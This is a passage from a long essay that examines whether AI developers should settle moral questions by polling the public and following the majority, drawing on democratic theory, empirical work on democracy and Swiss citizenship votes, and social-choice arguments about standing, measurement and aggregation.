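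Setting floors for groups instead of individuals would limit the power of a single eccentric, but somebody would have to define the groups. Such rules also reward exaggeration, because they give extra weight to people who claim to be badly harmed. Feffer and colleagues warn that groups may be able to vote strategically under a similar method, which minimises the greatest regret of any group.

Protecting the worst-off also requires better data than most developers collect. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a designer who cares about equality would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the designer can't identify the more equal answer from only one comparison per annotator.

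### Majorities that rotate and trade votes

An older reply from defenders of majority rule is that democracies contain many minorities and no permanent majority. Madison argued that a large republic would include so many interests that a majority would seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. A farmer might be in the minority on religion and trade but in the majority on taxes. If each person has an independent 51% chance of being on the winning side of each vote, a given person is extremely unlikely to lose as many as 70 votes out of 100.

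Rotation deals with persistent minorities but not with strength of preference. In the example where 51 people gain 1 each and 49 lose 10 each, everyone ended up worse off because the losses rotated. To address strength of preference, a defender of majority rule can appeal to vote trading.

| | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | −10 | +1 | +1 | −8 |
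| Second proposal | +1 | −10 | +1 | −8 |

If each legislator votes for whatever benefits them, both proposals pass by two votes to one. But legislator 1 can offer to oppose the second proposal if legislator 2 opposes the first. Both proposals then fail, and legislators 1 and 2 each avoid a net loss of 9. They learn which issues matter most to each other without anyone having to measure utility.

Vote trading can also create the persistent minorities it is supposed to prevent. Suppose legislators 1 and 2 each want a project that benefits them by 3 and harms each of the others by 2. If they vote for each other's projects, they each gain 1 and legislator 3 loses 4. If the partnership lasts, legislator 3 is in a persistent minority.

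Vote trading depends on repeated dealings. Two legislators have to know what is coming up for a vote and what the other wants. Since they may vote on different days, each must also be able to see whether the other has kept the bargain, and to refuse future deals if not. Annotators usually can't do any of this. They judge the answers they are given without knowing who else is judging or how, and they may never work on the project again. An annotator who would give way on violent fiction in return for more caution about medical advice therefore can't find anyone to trade with.

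Different people may lose on different questions in a poll, and developers could test for this by counting how often each respondent disagrees with the result. If the same people lose on most questions, the reply that losses rotate fails for that poll. It fails completely under majority voting in the model that Feffer and colleagues use, because the two groups stay the same from one dilemma to the next and the larger group always wins.

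Developers could imitate vote trading by giving each respondent a fixed number of votes to spread over several questions. In the first example, legislators 1 and 2 could each put two votes against the proposal that would hurt them, while legislator 3 put one vote in favour of each. Both proposals would fail by two votes to one, and the legislators would not need to bargain or trust each other. This method compares how much each person cares about different questions, so nobody has to compare utilities between people. But respondents would still have reasons to vote tactically, for example by saving their votes for questions they expected to be close. The developers would also still choose which questions to group together.

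## What makes democracies work

Legislators can trade votes because they meet repeatedly, which has little to do with majority rule. Democracy's other successes may also have little to do with it. Premise 3 is that voting is flawed but works well enough to be justified. Democracies do have a good record in several respects, but that record supports using majority voting for AI only if majority voting is responsible for much of it. A poll for an AI system includes the voting but leaves out most of the institutions around it.

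### How well democracies do

International IDEA's *Democracy as Engine for Social Development* (2026) reports that measures of political equality, such as equality between genders and between social groups, are about 40–47% higher in democracies than elsewhere. These averages do not show that democracy is the cause, because countries that became democracies may already have differed from the rest.

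To isolate the effect of democracy on income, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They count 122 transitions to democracy in that period and 71 away from it. Countries often democratise after an economic slump, so some of the growth that follows would have happened anyway. The researchers allow for this with the model

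$$y_{ct} = \beta D_{ct} + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma_j\, y_{c,t-j} + \alpha_c + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ct}.$$

Here $y_{ct}$ is the logarithm of income per person in country $c$ in year $t$, and $D_{ct}$ is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 if not. The four earlier incomes account for the slump, $\alpha_c$ for lasting differences between countries, $\delta_t$ for events that affect every country in the same year, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ for everything else. They estimate that 25 years after democratising, a country's income per person is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. Two other methods gave similar results. One relies on the fact that transitions tend to spread through a region, so their timing depends less on each country's own prospects.

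Other economists dispute the size of the effect, and some doubt that it exists. Eberhardt, who lets the effect differ from country to country, puts the long-run average at 10%. *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* surveyed 165 experts to identify which transitions had happened because of economic turmoil, and found no sign that the other transitions had raised growth. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) concludes that democracies generally have no built-in economic advantage over autocracies, though they tend to grow more steadily. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reports estimates of the immediate effect very similar to those of Acemoglu and colleagues, but it re-analyses their data, so it is not independent confirmation.

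Data on countries may be too sparse to settle whether democracy makes them richer. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) took real records of democracy and income since 1800 and shuffled them, so that a country's income had no connection with its political history. He then added an effect of known size and counted how often a standard method detected it. Democracy had to make countries about 16% richer for the method to detect the effect 80% of the time. Across many reasonable versions of the analysis, the average estimate from the real data is only 9%. If the true effect is that small, many studies will miss it, and those that find it will tend to overestimate it.

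Acemoglu and colleagues also found that fewer children die after a country democratises. In their main model, which allows for changes in income, child mortality is about a fifth lower after 25 years. Two methods based on regional waves of democratisation gave reductions of about 25% and 44%, but the one that gave 44% failed a standard test of its assumptions.

Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of democracy on economic, human, and societal development*, reviewed research published since 2010. They conclude that democracy improves growth, population health, gender equality and peace, but that findings on economic inequality, poverty, corruption and education are mixed or null. The result for inequality is awkward for anyone who thinks democracies work by giving majorities what they want. In most countries more than half the population earns less than the average income,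 so a majority would gain from redistribution. (Voters may of course oppose it for other reasons.)

Premise 3 is therefore reasonable if "works" means that democracies tend to be healthier and more peaceful, and probably no poorer, than they would be under another system. But this evidence is about whole systems of government, so it is little help in judging how often a majority is right on a particular moral question.

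### What comes with the vote

Acemoglu and colleagues say their measure of democracy captures "a bundle of institutions": competitive elections, checks on the executive, and a political process open to different groups. These institutions improve together after a transition, so we can't tell from the study which of them raises incomes or reduces child deaths.

The political scientist Robert Dahl listed six institutions that a large democracy needs: elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections; freedom of expression; alternative sources of information; freedom to form associations; and inclusive citizenship. Majority rule is not on the list, and elections don't require it. In 2024, for example, Britain's Labour Party won nearly two-thirds of the seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the votes.

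Many countries hold elections without the rest of the list. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, extend the method of Acemoglu and colleagues to 2024 and separate these "hybrid regimes" from both full democracies and full autocracies. They estimate that moving from a hybrid regime to full democracy raises income by about 0.66% at first. Since roughly 97.3% of any income difference carries over to the next year, the gain eventually builds up to

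$$\frac{0.66}{1-0.973} \approx 24\%.$$

A permanent move from a hybrid regime to autocracy raises income by about 18%. The figures suggest that partial democracy is worse than either full democracy or autocracy, but both have margins of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way, so they do not show that democracies outperform autocracies.

Campos and colleagues also find that countries leaving autocracy gained if they reached full democracy within five years and lost if they stalled. They acknowledge that sorting countries by what happened later may bias this comparison. The study gives no support to the idea that holding votes is enough, but it does not test honest majority voting on its own, because hybrid regimes often rig their elections or harass the opposition.

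The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that the advantage of democracy is that people can remove their rulers without bloodshed. On this view, voters don't need to choose a government wisely, as long as they notice later if it has governed badly.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski pointed out that power could change hands peacefully without anyone counting votes. Suppose a coin toss chose the government every few years. The losing party would have a reason to accept the result, because it might win the next toss but could lose everything by rebelling. Counting votes helps, he argued, because it shows the losers how many people they would have to fight. But much of the peace comes from the losers expecting another chance, and people whose view loses in a poll for an AI system can't expect one unless the developers promise another poll.

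The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. India suffered famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943, but has had none on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions of people. Critics cite deaths from hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these were exceptions depends partly on what counts as a famine.

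Sen attributed the pattern to wider public anger rather than to the victims' votes. A famine usually threatens less than a tenth of the population, too few to bring down a government by themselves. It endangers the government when newspapers and opposition parties make other people angry about it. Sen also stressed that India has tolerated chronic undernutrition on a huge scale. The same electorate votes on both problems, but undernutrition attracts much less attention than famine.

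Established democracies have very rarely fought each other, although researchers disagree about how much of this is due to trade or Cold War alliances. Immanuel Kant offered the explanation most closely tied to majority rule in 1795, when he argued that citizens who must bear the burdens of a war will hesitate to agree to one. But this reasoning applies to war with any state, and democracies have fought many wars against non-democracies. Some researchers therefore give more weight to open debate and limits on leaders, which help one democracy judge whether another's promises and threats are serious.

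Other institutions slow majorities down or overrule them. Courts can strike down laws that violate rights, and a second chamber can delay a bill, a power Churchill defended in 1947. Representatives can question witnesses and amend a proposal before they vote on it. Elections recur, so a later majority can repeal laws that an earlier one passed.

Arend Lijphart compared 36 democracies in *Patterns of Democracy* (1999) to see whether sharing power makes them work better. In what he called majoritarian democracies, such as Britain, one party usually governs alone. In consensus democracies, such as Switzerland, parties share power in broad coalitions and win seats roughly in proportion to their votes. Lijphart found that consensus democracies did better on women's representation, turnout and economic equality. They also managed their economies at least as well, although many people expect majoritarian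 democracies to be more effective.

He found much less difference on a second scale, which covers federalism, strong second chambers and courts that can strike down legislation. So his results support sharing power between parties more than they support formal checks on whoever holds it. They are only suggestive, because the 36 countries differ in many other ways, and several of the consensus democracies are wealthy northern European states that might have done well under either system.

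### Swiss votes on citizenship

Court rulings in Switzerland came closer to separating the popular vote from the institutions around it. Immigrants there apply for citizenship to the municipality where they live. In the early 1990s, about four-fifths of municipalities let citizens vote on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at an assembly. In a few, citizens received leaflets describing the applicants and then voted by secret ballot.

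*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) found that an applicant's country of origin affected the result of a citizenship application more than any other characteristic, including language skills. In secret ballots, the share of "no" votes was about 40% higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

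Yet Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013) reports a 2008 poll in which 88% of Swiss voters said these decisions should not discriminate by country of origin. The poll was national and the ballots were local and mostly earlier, so the two groups were not the same. Some respondents may also have given the answer they thought respectable. The contrast partly supports polling, because a rule based on the poll would have treated immigrants better than the ballots did. But it also means developers could get opposite results depending on whether they ask about a principle or about cases.

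In 2003 Switzerland's Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship applications were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, which voters in a secret ballot don't do. After further rulings and new cantonal laws, about 600 municipalities had to hand these decisions to their elected councils.

Hainmueller and Hangartner, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), measured the effect of moving naturalisation decisions from popular votes to councils, using data from about 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009. Under popular votes, municipalities naturalised an average of 2% of their eligible foreign residents each year. Moving the decision to the council raised this rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60% (95% confidence interval 44% to 79%). The estimated increase passed 100% within three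 years. Without the change, about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens over five years.

The applicants had not changed. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so people had applied before they could know who would decide. Naturalisation rates in the municipalities that switched had not been diverging from those in the others over the previous five years. Naturalisations of people married to Swiss citizens, which a federal office decides, did not jump either.

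The study compares majority votes by citizens, who don't have to explain their decisions, with majority votes by councillors, who must give reasons that a court can review. It is therefore not evidence against majority rule as such. Hainmueller and Hangartner think the duty to give reasons explains much of the difference. A councillor may be as prejudiced as the voters, but would find it harder to act on that prejudice.

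Several findings fit their explanation. The change helped applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia most. It had a large effect where the main anti-immigration party was strong and almost none where the party was weak. Under councils, naturalisation rates rose in the year after applicants won appeals in court, but under popular votes appeals made no difference. Of the 37 municipal secretaries who discussed the reasons in interviews, 25 said that the duty to justify a rejection played a major role.

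Better information is a less likely explanation, because many voters had already received detailed leaflets or questioned the applicants in person. The increase was also similar whether citizens had previously decided at an assembly (72%) or by secret ballot (80%), so the chance to discuss applicants seems to have made little difference. Councillors may simply have been more tolerant, which is harder to rule out. The researchers have no direct measure of councillors' views, but they point out that the main anti-immigration party tended to hold more council seats where it won more of the local vote in federal elections.

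More naturalisations do not necessarily mean better decisions, but Swiss law provided a standard for judging the decisions that did not depend on the vote. It allowed rejection for poor language skills or poor integration but not for origin, and popular votes broke this rule more often.

The economist John Matsusaka has pointed out that legislatures harm minorities too. Elected legislatures passed nearly all the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South, and elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. These examples show that having politicians decide instead of voters is not enough to protect minorities, though they do not show whether popular votes would have done better or worse. Courts do not always protect minorities either. The Supreme Court upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans in 1944.

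Hainmueller and Hangartner warn against concluding that popular votes generally harm minorities, but they expect votes on whole groups to be harsher than votes on individuals, because people tend to judge individuals more kindly than the groups they belong to. If so, the Moral Machine has a similar weakness, because it described its characters only as types, such as an elderly man or a female doctor.

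A defender of majority rule might reply that the court's authority also came from a vote, since Swiss voters approved the current constitution in a 1999 referendum. That vote is a good reason to think majorities can see the need to restrain themselves. It is a better argument for asking the public which safeguards an AI system should have than for polling them on individual dilemmas without any safeguards.

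### A democracy and a polled AI system compared

The table compares a typical constitutional democracy with an AI system whose developers trained it on a poll and made no further arrangements.

| | Democracy | AI system trained on a poll |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse a decision? | The legislature, a new majority after an election, or a court | The developer, or a government that regulates it |
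| Who answers for it? | Politicians, who can lose office | The developer, to customers, investors and regulators |
| Who can appeal? | People whose legal rights it affects | People with a legal claim, or whoever the developer agrees to hear |
| When do people give their views again? | At regular elections, which the law requires | When the developer decides to collect new data |
| What lies outside the vote? | Rights that ordinary majorities cannot remove | Whatever the law or the developer excludes |

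Most entries in the right-hand column depend on the developer or the surrounding democracy, and none depends on the respondents. Like the Swiss voters who used secret ballots, respondents decide how a system will treat other people without having to give those people a reason.

Some of the differences favour the AI system. A developer can correct a bad rule in days, while a legislature may take months, but the developer can just as quickly drop a rule that the public supports. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's moral views can switch to another chatbot far more easily than a citizen can move to another country, though a pedestrian can't choose the software in an approaching car.

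Developers could also narrow the gap by setting a date for the next poll, publishing reasons for each rule, letting an outside panel hear complaints, and telling respondents beforehand which characteristics the system will ignore. Noothigattu and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they would use their vote only where the law does not dictate an answer. But each of these arrangements makes the system more like a democracy by adding something other than the poll. If they are what make the system acceptable, the democracy argument supports them at least as much as it supports following the majority.

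### Better than which alternative?

Churchill ranked democracy above the other forms of government that people have tried. Much of the case for that ranking is that citizens can vote out a bad government but may have to fight to remove a dictator. This advantage does not help to choose between ways of designing an AI system, because the same developer remains in charge whether it polls the public, appoints a panel or consults nobody.

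A king who commissions an accurate survey of his subjects every year and does whatever most of them recommend may govern better as a result. But he has not introduced democracy, because his subjects cannot make him hold the next survey or obey it. So evidence that democracies outperform monarchies would not show that he should follow the survey rather than, for example, appoint independent judges.

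There is little evidence on how the options actually open to a designer compare with each other, and even the Swiss data are not enough to rank them all. About 1% of municipalities left citizenship decisions to appointed commissions, the nearest equivalent to an expert panel. These commissions appeared to have slightly higher naturalisation rates than elected councils, but there were too few of them to tell whether the difference was real.

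The best reply in defence of polls is that the usual alternative is a handful of employees at a technology company, not a parliament or a well-run commission. These employees may have similar backgrounds, and their employer has a commercial interest in the answer. They can learn from a poll that people elsewhere see a question differently, or that a rule they thought obvious offends most of the public. The revised jury theorem also implies that a large group is more likely to be right than a few people who have the same evidence and no special skill in judging it.

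The Swiss study does not undermine this reply. If Hainmueller and Hangartner are right, councils did better because they had to give reasons and face appeals, not because they were small. Developers who decide in private have neither constraint. In that respect they are like the voters who cast secret ballots, but there are far fewer of them and nobody chose them to represent the public.

Developers who use a poll still exercise their own judgement. They choose the questions, the respondents and the aggregation rule, so the result combines their views with the public's. A poll can also make them less accountable. A company has to defend a rule it wrote itself, but if it followed a poll, it can say that the public chose the rule, even though no respondent can be called to explain the choice.

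So the reply supports consulting the public before developers decide, most strongly where they would otherwise consult nobody, but not treating the result as final. Developers could instead be required to publish the result and explain why they followed or rejected it. This would keep the information from the poll and add some of the pressure that Swiss councillors faced.

Researchers could test whether this works by giving the same cases to many poll respondents, a company's own staff, and a panel that has to justify its decisions to an outside reviewer. Some pairs of cases would differ only in a characteristic that decision-makers are legally required to ignore, such as a person's origin. Researchers would then count how often each group's verdict changed with that characteristic. Like the Swiss study, this would compare the groups on one standard that does not depend on the vote, but it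 would not show which group was right about morality in general.

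## What a majority vote can authorise

Developers who follow a poll don't have to claim that the majority was right. Elected governments make mistakes too, and people still have reason to obey many of the laws they pass. A decision is legitimate if the procedure behind it gives people reason to accept it, whether or not it is correct. If a poll could make a developer's decision legitimate, much of the evidence that majorities err would not undermine the democracy argument.

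In 1984, Derek Parfit used an example to distinguish whether a policy is democratically legitimate from whether it is morally right. In the example, which Rosebury (2021) discusses in *The Moral Weight of a Democratic Majority*, an electorate favours an energy policy that benefits its own members and greatly damages future generations. Parfit's point is that legitimacy depends on how a society makes its decisions, so showing that the policy is legitimate cannot settle whether it is right.

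Rosebury agrees, but thinks a vote can still count in a policy's favour. Suppose local law calls for a ballot on whether to put a village's floral garden at its west end or its east end, and most villagers vote for the west end. If nothing else of moral importance favours either site, Rosebury concludes that the vote makes the west end the morally right place for the garden. The vote's legal authority is only part of the reason. An old by-law might instead have let an absent squire decide, and his choice would have been equally lawful, but few people who value democracy would give it the same moral force.

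Now suppose the same villagers vote to drive out a family because of its religion. Rosebury counts religious persecution among the wrongs that a majority can support, and he doesn't explain such majorities away by assuming they were deceived. The ballot is as fair as before, but the family has a claim against persecution that doesn't depend on the neighbours' votes, whereas nobody had a claim to a garden at the east end.

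A majority vote might well settle some questions about AI systems, such as how formally a chatbot should address strangers, but it could not settle whether the chatbot may help a landlord turn away tenants because of their religion.

### Votes that bind even when they are wrong

Several philosophers argue that a fair vote can bind people who disagree with the result, even if those people are right. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron considers people who need to act together but disagree about what to do. He argues that majority voting gives each person's view the most weight it can have while everyone's view counts equally. Someone who ignores the result therefore gives their own judgement more weight than anyone else's.

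Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), adds that people tend to be biased towards their own interests, so each has reason to want a procedure that visibly treats them as an equal. Overriding its result treats fellow citizens as inferiors. The majority's authority comes from this equality, so it ends when the majority denies equality to others, for example by taking away their votes or their freedom of speech. On this view, the villagers who voted to drive out the family had no authority to decide that question.

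David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness is not enough. Tossing a coin also treats everyone equally, but hardly anyone would want to make laws that way. He compares democracy to a jury. A jury that convicts after a proper trial may be wrong, but a jailer who doubts the verdict still shouldn't release the prisoner. Estlund thinks the verdict has this force partly because trials tend to get the answer right. He argues that a democratic procedure likewise has to do better than chance, and that people with a wide range of reasonable views have to be able to accept it.

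Someone who defends AI polls on Estlund's grounds therefore needs evidence that respondents do better than a coin toss, which is hard to get for disputed moral questions. Waldron's grounds don't require that evidence, but they apply only to a group of people who need a common decision and who each have an equal part in making it.

### Some moral weight

Rosebury makes the weaker claim that a majority has some moral weight, in proportion to its size, but that other considerations can outweigh it. His main reason is that every citizen has equal standing, so the side with more citizens counts for more. His other reasons depend on consequences. A majority's preferences are a rough guide to what will make its members happy, and its opinions are a rough guide to the truth on matters of common experience, such as bringing up children. A political system is also likely to be more stable if people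 feel that it gives their views due weight.

He draws an equally modest conclusion from Churchill's defence of democracy. If democracy is merely better than the alternatives, its results cannot be conclusive: "An imperfect process can't give you a perfect justification." So even if polling respondents is just like voting, a majority gives the developer only one reason among others, and it doesn't follow that the system should do whatever the majority judges right.

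If the weight of a majority vote is proportional to the size of the majority, a large enough crowd voting to drive out the family might seem to outweigh the family's claim. Rosebury can avoid this problem because he thinks some rights hold even against a majority. Some of these rights protect people from very serious wrongs, such as torture, while others, such as free expression, are part of the equality that gives votes their weight. But someone then has to identify those rights without relying on the vote.

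### From ballots to collected judgements

Some of Rosebury's reasons apply to polls as well as elections. A survey can show what people want or have learned from experience, even if they do not think of themselves as voting, and he says politicians may properly pay attention to opinion polls. But a developer who uses a survey this way is gathering information and remains responsible for the decision. The survey could authorise the decision only if it met the conditions that give a vote its authority.

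Waldron's argument begins with the need for a common decision. The garden can't be at both ends of the village, and a pedestrian can't choose a different rule for each approaching car. But many AI systems can treat users differently. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who considers nudity wrong and wants their own phone to block nude images. Deciding what this person's phone shows by combining every user's views would violate their autonomy. Baum and Slavkovik draw on Amartya Sen's proposed condition that social choice should leave some matters to the individual. A majority's support for a common rule gives the developer little reason to impose it when no common rule is necessary.

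People also need to know that they are deciding something. Suppose a visitor asks villagers in the street which end of the village is prettier, and the council then counts their answers as votes. The villagers could complain that they would have thought longer, argued with their neighbours and considered practical matters such as drainage if they had known. People who judge car crashes on a research website, or compare chatbot answers for a fee, could make the same complaint if nobody told them what their answers would decide.

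An article in The Conversation similarly criticises the Moral Machine, arguing that democracy involves participation, debate and mutual justification, and that agreement with other people's views doesn't justify a car's choice. A human driver could hardly defend hitting someone by saying that most people would have done the same. This is a good reply to a developer who treats the poll as proof that the choice was right. It is less decisive about legitimacy, because an official who closes a road can sometimes defend the closure by saying that residents voted for it. The official has this defence because the residents had the power to decide, which the people who agree with the driver did not.

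The people who live under a rule should be the ones with a say in it. A village's ballot binds only that village, but a chatbot trained on the judgements of annotators in a few countries may answer users everywhere. Developers don't have to ask every user, since Steingrüber and Baum count choosing people by lot among the procedures that can be democratic. But they warn against treating RLHF or crowdsourcing as democratic in itself. These are techniques for building norms into a system, and a company could as easily apply them to the judgements of moral philosophers as to the public's. Any democratic authority has to come from how the developers chose the respondents and what power the respondents had.

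Respondents would also need a way to repeal the result. Rosebury insists that an electorate must be able to change its mind, partly because its membership changes. He estimates, from rough figures for deaths and eighteenth birthdays, that the electorate of England and Wales changed by about five million people in four years. If nobody can revisit a vote, people remain bound by a majority that no longer exists. The same happens if developers train a model once on collected judgements and never update it.

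Finally, it isn't obvious what the vote is supposed to authorise. A law tells people what to do, while a chatbot that refuses a request gives nobody an order. Steingrüber and Baum think the more promising case for democratic methods concerns coercion, and they list what its supporters have to show:

- a system's built-in norms can coerce its users;
- this coercion would be illegitimate;
- a democratic procedure would justify it;
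- relying on experts would not.

The claim about coercion is weak for a chatbot that users can easily replace, but much stronger for a system that decides who receives unemployment benefit.

### Himmelreich's objection to wider participation

One response to these problems is to give the public a larger part in designing and governing AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes this. He argues that wider participation does not meet a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks it creates its own moral oversights and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

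A transport regulator that answers to an elected legislature could set the rule for driverless cars, using a survey as advice instead of letting a poll decide. This is harder for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, because they share neither a legislature nor a regulator.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that some AI systems meet Himmelreich's tests for needing democratic approval. One test is whether something has pervasive effects on people's lives. Himmelreich holds that AI never does by itself, because it always operates within an institution that already has the relevant power. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not have their influence without their algorithms. They also point to software that governments use to detect benefit fraud or predict crime, which is coercive as well as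 pervasive. Civil servants often introduce these systems on their own authority, as researchers found in Dutch municipalities, so citizens have no part in the decision.

This shows that existing institutions leave gaps. Himmelreich could answer that the Dutch case calls for better control of civil servants, which is the kind of reform he recommends. That answer is weaker for a search engine, because a private company runs it.

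Himmelreich points out that the most marginalised people often lack the time, money and freedom to organise. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, but concede that this won't help everyone, since some people on unemployment benefit can't work and so may be unable to take part. They add that others will have to find a different way to represent these people.

Wielinga and Buijsman argue that the people a system affects should have a voice that decision-makers take seriously, even if listening doesn't improve the outcome. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues on an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked had no such effect. Wielinga and Buijsman attribute the increase largely to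 people being heard, but allow that participants may have discovered that the division was already the best available. The experiment measured perceived fairness rather than legitimacy, but it suggests that a poll would lose something if respondents couldn't discuss or alter the result.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend democratisation more broadly. They call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. These critics can all reject the democracy argument, because people can have a voice in a decision without the majority deciding it.

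### Three choices that come before the count

Even a vote with full authority has to start from choices that somebody else made. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides these into *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how designers identify those views) and *aggregation* (how they combine them). One of his examples is how fast driverless cars should travel. Going faster saves the occupants time, while going slower saves energy and reduces pollution for everyone else.

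Suppose a town of 100 people has to choose a standard setting for its cars.

| Group | People | Setting they pick for their own trips | Setting they think all cars should use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fast drivers | 40 | Fast | Fast |
| Environmentalists who drive fast | 20 | Fast | Slow |
| Other adults | 15 | Slow | Slow |
| Children under 15 | 25 | Slow | Slow |

If the designers ask everyone which setting all cars should use and decide by majority vote, the slow setting wins. If they change whom they ask, what they ask, or how they combine the answers, the slow setting loses.

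| Whose views | What designers measure | How they combine the views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Judgements about all cars | Count heads | Slow, 60–40 |
| Adults' only | Judgements about all cars | Count heads | Fast, 40–35 |
| Everyone's | Choices for their own trips | Count heads | Fast, 60–40 |
| Everyone's | Judgements about all cars | One vote per district | Fast, 3–2 |

The last row assumes five districts of 20 people. Thirteen committed fast drivers live in each of three districts, which they win 13–7. The one remaining committed fast driver lives in one of the other two districts, both of which the slow setting wins easily.

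Leaving out children changes the result even though nobody's opinion has changed. Seth Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that democracies exclude them because they may not be able to make reasoned judgements. He thinks excluding them may matter little if their parents have a say, since parents care a lot about their children's future. His argument assumes that parents will put their children's interests ahead of their own when the two conflict.

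People who don't exist yet have no such representatives. If the designers count only adults, adding six future residents who would prefer the slow setting gives it a 41–40 majority. But someone would have to speak for those residents and decide how many to include. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living, so if each future person counted once, the living might never win a vote.

Animals raise both problems. Deer can't say how fast cars should go, and if a designer gave every living thing one vote, bacteria would outvote everything else. Seth Baum gives the example of robots that manage livestock. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse. They might treat the animals better if they learn from them too, but they might also produce less meat or even set the animals free.

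People may vote on behalf of others in a poll, and its designers can protect animals without giving them votes. The protection then depends on the respondents' sympathy or on a moral rule that the designers have added.

How to measure people's views is just as contestable. The 20 environmentalists drive fast but think everyone should drive slowly, and designers could treat either their behaviour or their stated opinion as their real view. The same problem arises in measuring how much people care about the future. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates of the annual rate at which people discount future gains and losses ranged from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that pollution in fifty years matters more than the same pollution today, while an infinite rate means that future pollution doesn't matter at all.

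Some researchers would avoid such contradictions by asking what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. Seth Baum doubts that reflection always improves moral views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out.

Designers can also choose an aggregation rule without noticing. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from each conversation it had on Twitter, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence. In effect, people had one vote per message, but nobody had to defend that principle because nobody had presented it as a voting rule. A vocal minority soon taught Tay to be obscene.

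### Voting on the rule

If designers left these choices to the public as well, they would still have to decide who could vote on them and by what rule. Suppose the people in the town support whichever arrangement produces the speed they favour. If only the 75 adults vote on whether to count children, they exclude them by 40 to 35. If the children can vote on it too, the town includes them by 60 to 40. Similarly, the town keeps its districts if it votes by district, but abolishes them if it votes by simple headcount. Each arrangement wins when the vote is held under that arrangement, so holding another vote doesn't show which one was right.

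Electorates sometimes vote to include more people. Seth Baum points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. That was a good decision, but women's claim to the vote did not depend on men's agreement, because otherwise the men who had previously refused would have done nothing wrong.

The alternatives to polling face the same regress, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. Someone has to choose an expert panel's members, its question and its way of settling disagreements. A designer who programs in a favourite moral theory gives standing to only one person, the designer. If the theory is utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, the designer must still decide whether that total includes future people, animals and perhaps AI systems. Seth Baum thinks such decisions can matter more than whether the system follows a poll or a theory.

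But a defender of polls who relies on this reply can claim only that following society's views may reduce how much designers impose their own views, a point Seth Baum allows.

Democracies cope with the regress by starting from an imperfect rule and letting people change it. Rosebury accepts courts and other limits on majorities, provided voters can ultimately revise those limits. Developers could take the same approach, but they would still need to justify their starting rule. The obvious justification, that everyone the system affects should count equally, is itself a moral claim.

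### Where the moral theory goes

Baum and Slavkovik explain why polling doesn't remove the need for such claims. They break a machine's moral decision into stages. The system has to identify and evaluate the morally relevant features of each option, work out which options are permissible, and then choose one.

One example is a social media company deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing it respects norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up exposes the child but keeps available a photograph that is both a historical document and in the public domain. On this count, removal has one consideration in its favour and leaving the photograph up has two. If an option needs at least two favourable considerations, the company may only leave the photograph up. If any serious objection vetoes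 an option, neither is permitted.

The company could instead ask its users to vote. Each user would privately weigh the child's dignity against the historical record, and the company would see only the totals. The company would still have to make the three choices that Seth Baum describes. This illustrates Baum and Slavkovik's argument that combining people's opinions still relies on moral theory, but at a different point in the process, and often makes that theory harder to see.

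They also question whether everyone's opinion should always count equally. Phan Thi Kim Phúc, the girl in the photograph, is still alive. In an equal vote among millions of users, her view on whether strangers should see the photograph would make almost no difference.

Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state the moral assumptions behind voting, so that other people can challenge and revise them. They don't reject voting itself. A defender of polling could add that it can be useful to move a disagreement from the outcome to the procedure. Villagers who can't agree on where to put the garden may still agree to hold a ballot. This works best when people can't tell in advance which procedure will favour them. In the town with driverless cars they can easily tell, so the argument about speed would become an argument about whether to count children.

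### Principles that people could share

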